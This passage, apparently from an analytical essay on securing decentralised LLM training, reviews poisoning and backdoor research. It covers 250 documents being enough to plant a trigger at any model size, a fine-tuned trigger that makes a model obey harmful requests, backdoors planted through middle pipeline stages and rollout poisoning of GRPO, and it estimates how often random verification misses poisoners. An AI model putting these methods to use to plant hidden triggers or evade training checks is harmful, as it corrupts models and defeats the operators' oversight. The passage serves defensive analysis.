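An attacker can also plant a trigger by poisoning the training data, without sending a false gradient. BTARD's checks would not detect this if the poisoned documents were in the shared collection, because a checker that trained on the same documents would compute the same gradient.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger training set dilutes the effect of a few poisoned documents. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random. Each contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish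 whenever the trigger appeared. They tested 24 combinations of settings, with three training runs for each.

A hundred documents did not produce a working trigger, but 250 did for every size of model. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded, and the trigger caused a rise of over 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

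This differs from voting in volunteer computing, where a false result needs a large enough share of the votes. A plausible reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model a different response to it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data in other experiments. In one, the researchers resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the finding was the same even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The fine-tuned model scored about as well on standard tests of ability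 as one trained without poisoned data.

These numbers are worrying for a volunteer run. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, and an average round had 17 contributions, so one contributor's share was roughly 65 billion. The same amount of poison would be about 1/150,000 of that share. If the organiser checked a random 5% of contributions by repeating them exactly, someone who had put poison in 250 contributions would almost certainly be caught, but someone who had put it in only ten would have a 60% chance of escaping.

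It isn't known whether 250 documents would be enough in such a run. The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, and the study trained each model on a single stream of data, whereas a volunteer run averages one contributor's changes with those of many honest contributors. But a contributor who sends gradients isn't limited to the changes that ordinary documents would produce.

The study also tested only a few simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex ones, such as taking harmful actions in a particular situation, would need more examples. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They did not test whether triggers planted during initial training would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, and they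 call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. An organiser could add a final period of training on data it controls, but it would have no simple way to tell when an unknown trigger had gone.

### Attacks on split models and on rollouts

In a run that splits the model into stages, as Pluralis-8B did, a contributor may never see the training text. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) argues that someone who holds one middle stage could still plant a trigger. The attacker prepares an altered copy of the model in advance, then gradually adds the change to their own stage while the group trains. Keeping the first and last stages on the organiser's computers would therefore not prevent the attack.

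*SENTINEL* (2026) presents a defence that checks a split model's work stage by stage. It reports that the defence detected various attacks and kept training stable in systems with hundreds of computers. However, the attacks it tested were designed to interrupt training, so the results are weak evidence that the defence would detect a hidden trigger that lets training continue normally.

Contributors who supply only rollouts can also influence what the model learns. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) warns that attacks on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem, could poison a model. The reward for a mathematics problem may depend only on the final answer, but training on a rewarded solution makes its whole text more likely. An attacker could therefore add unwanted material to a correct solution and still earn the full reward. Recalculating the reward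 would not expose this, but Karvonen and colleagues' shared-seed test probably would, because the added words would differ from those the model should have chosen.

*Hail to the Thief* identified a few test deployments of this kind of training but no active system that paid contributors at the time. Templar's rollout project does pay them, so an attacker there could earn money while trying to corrupt the model.
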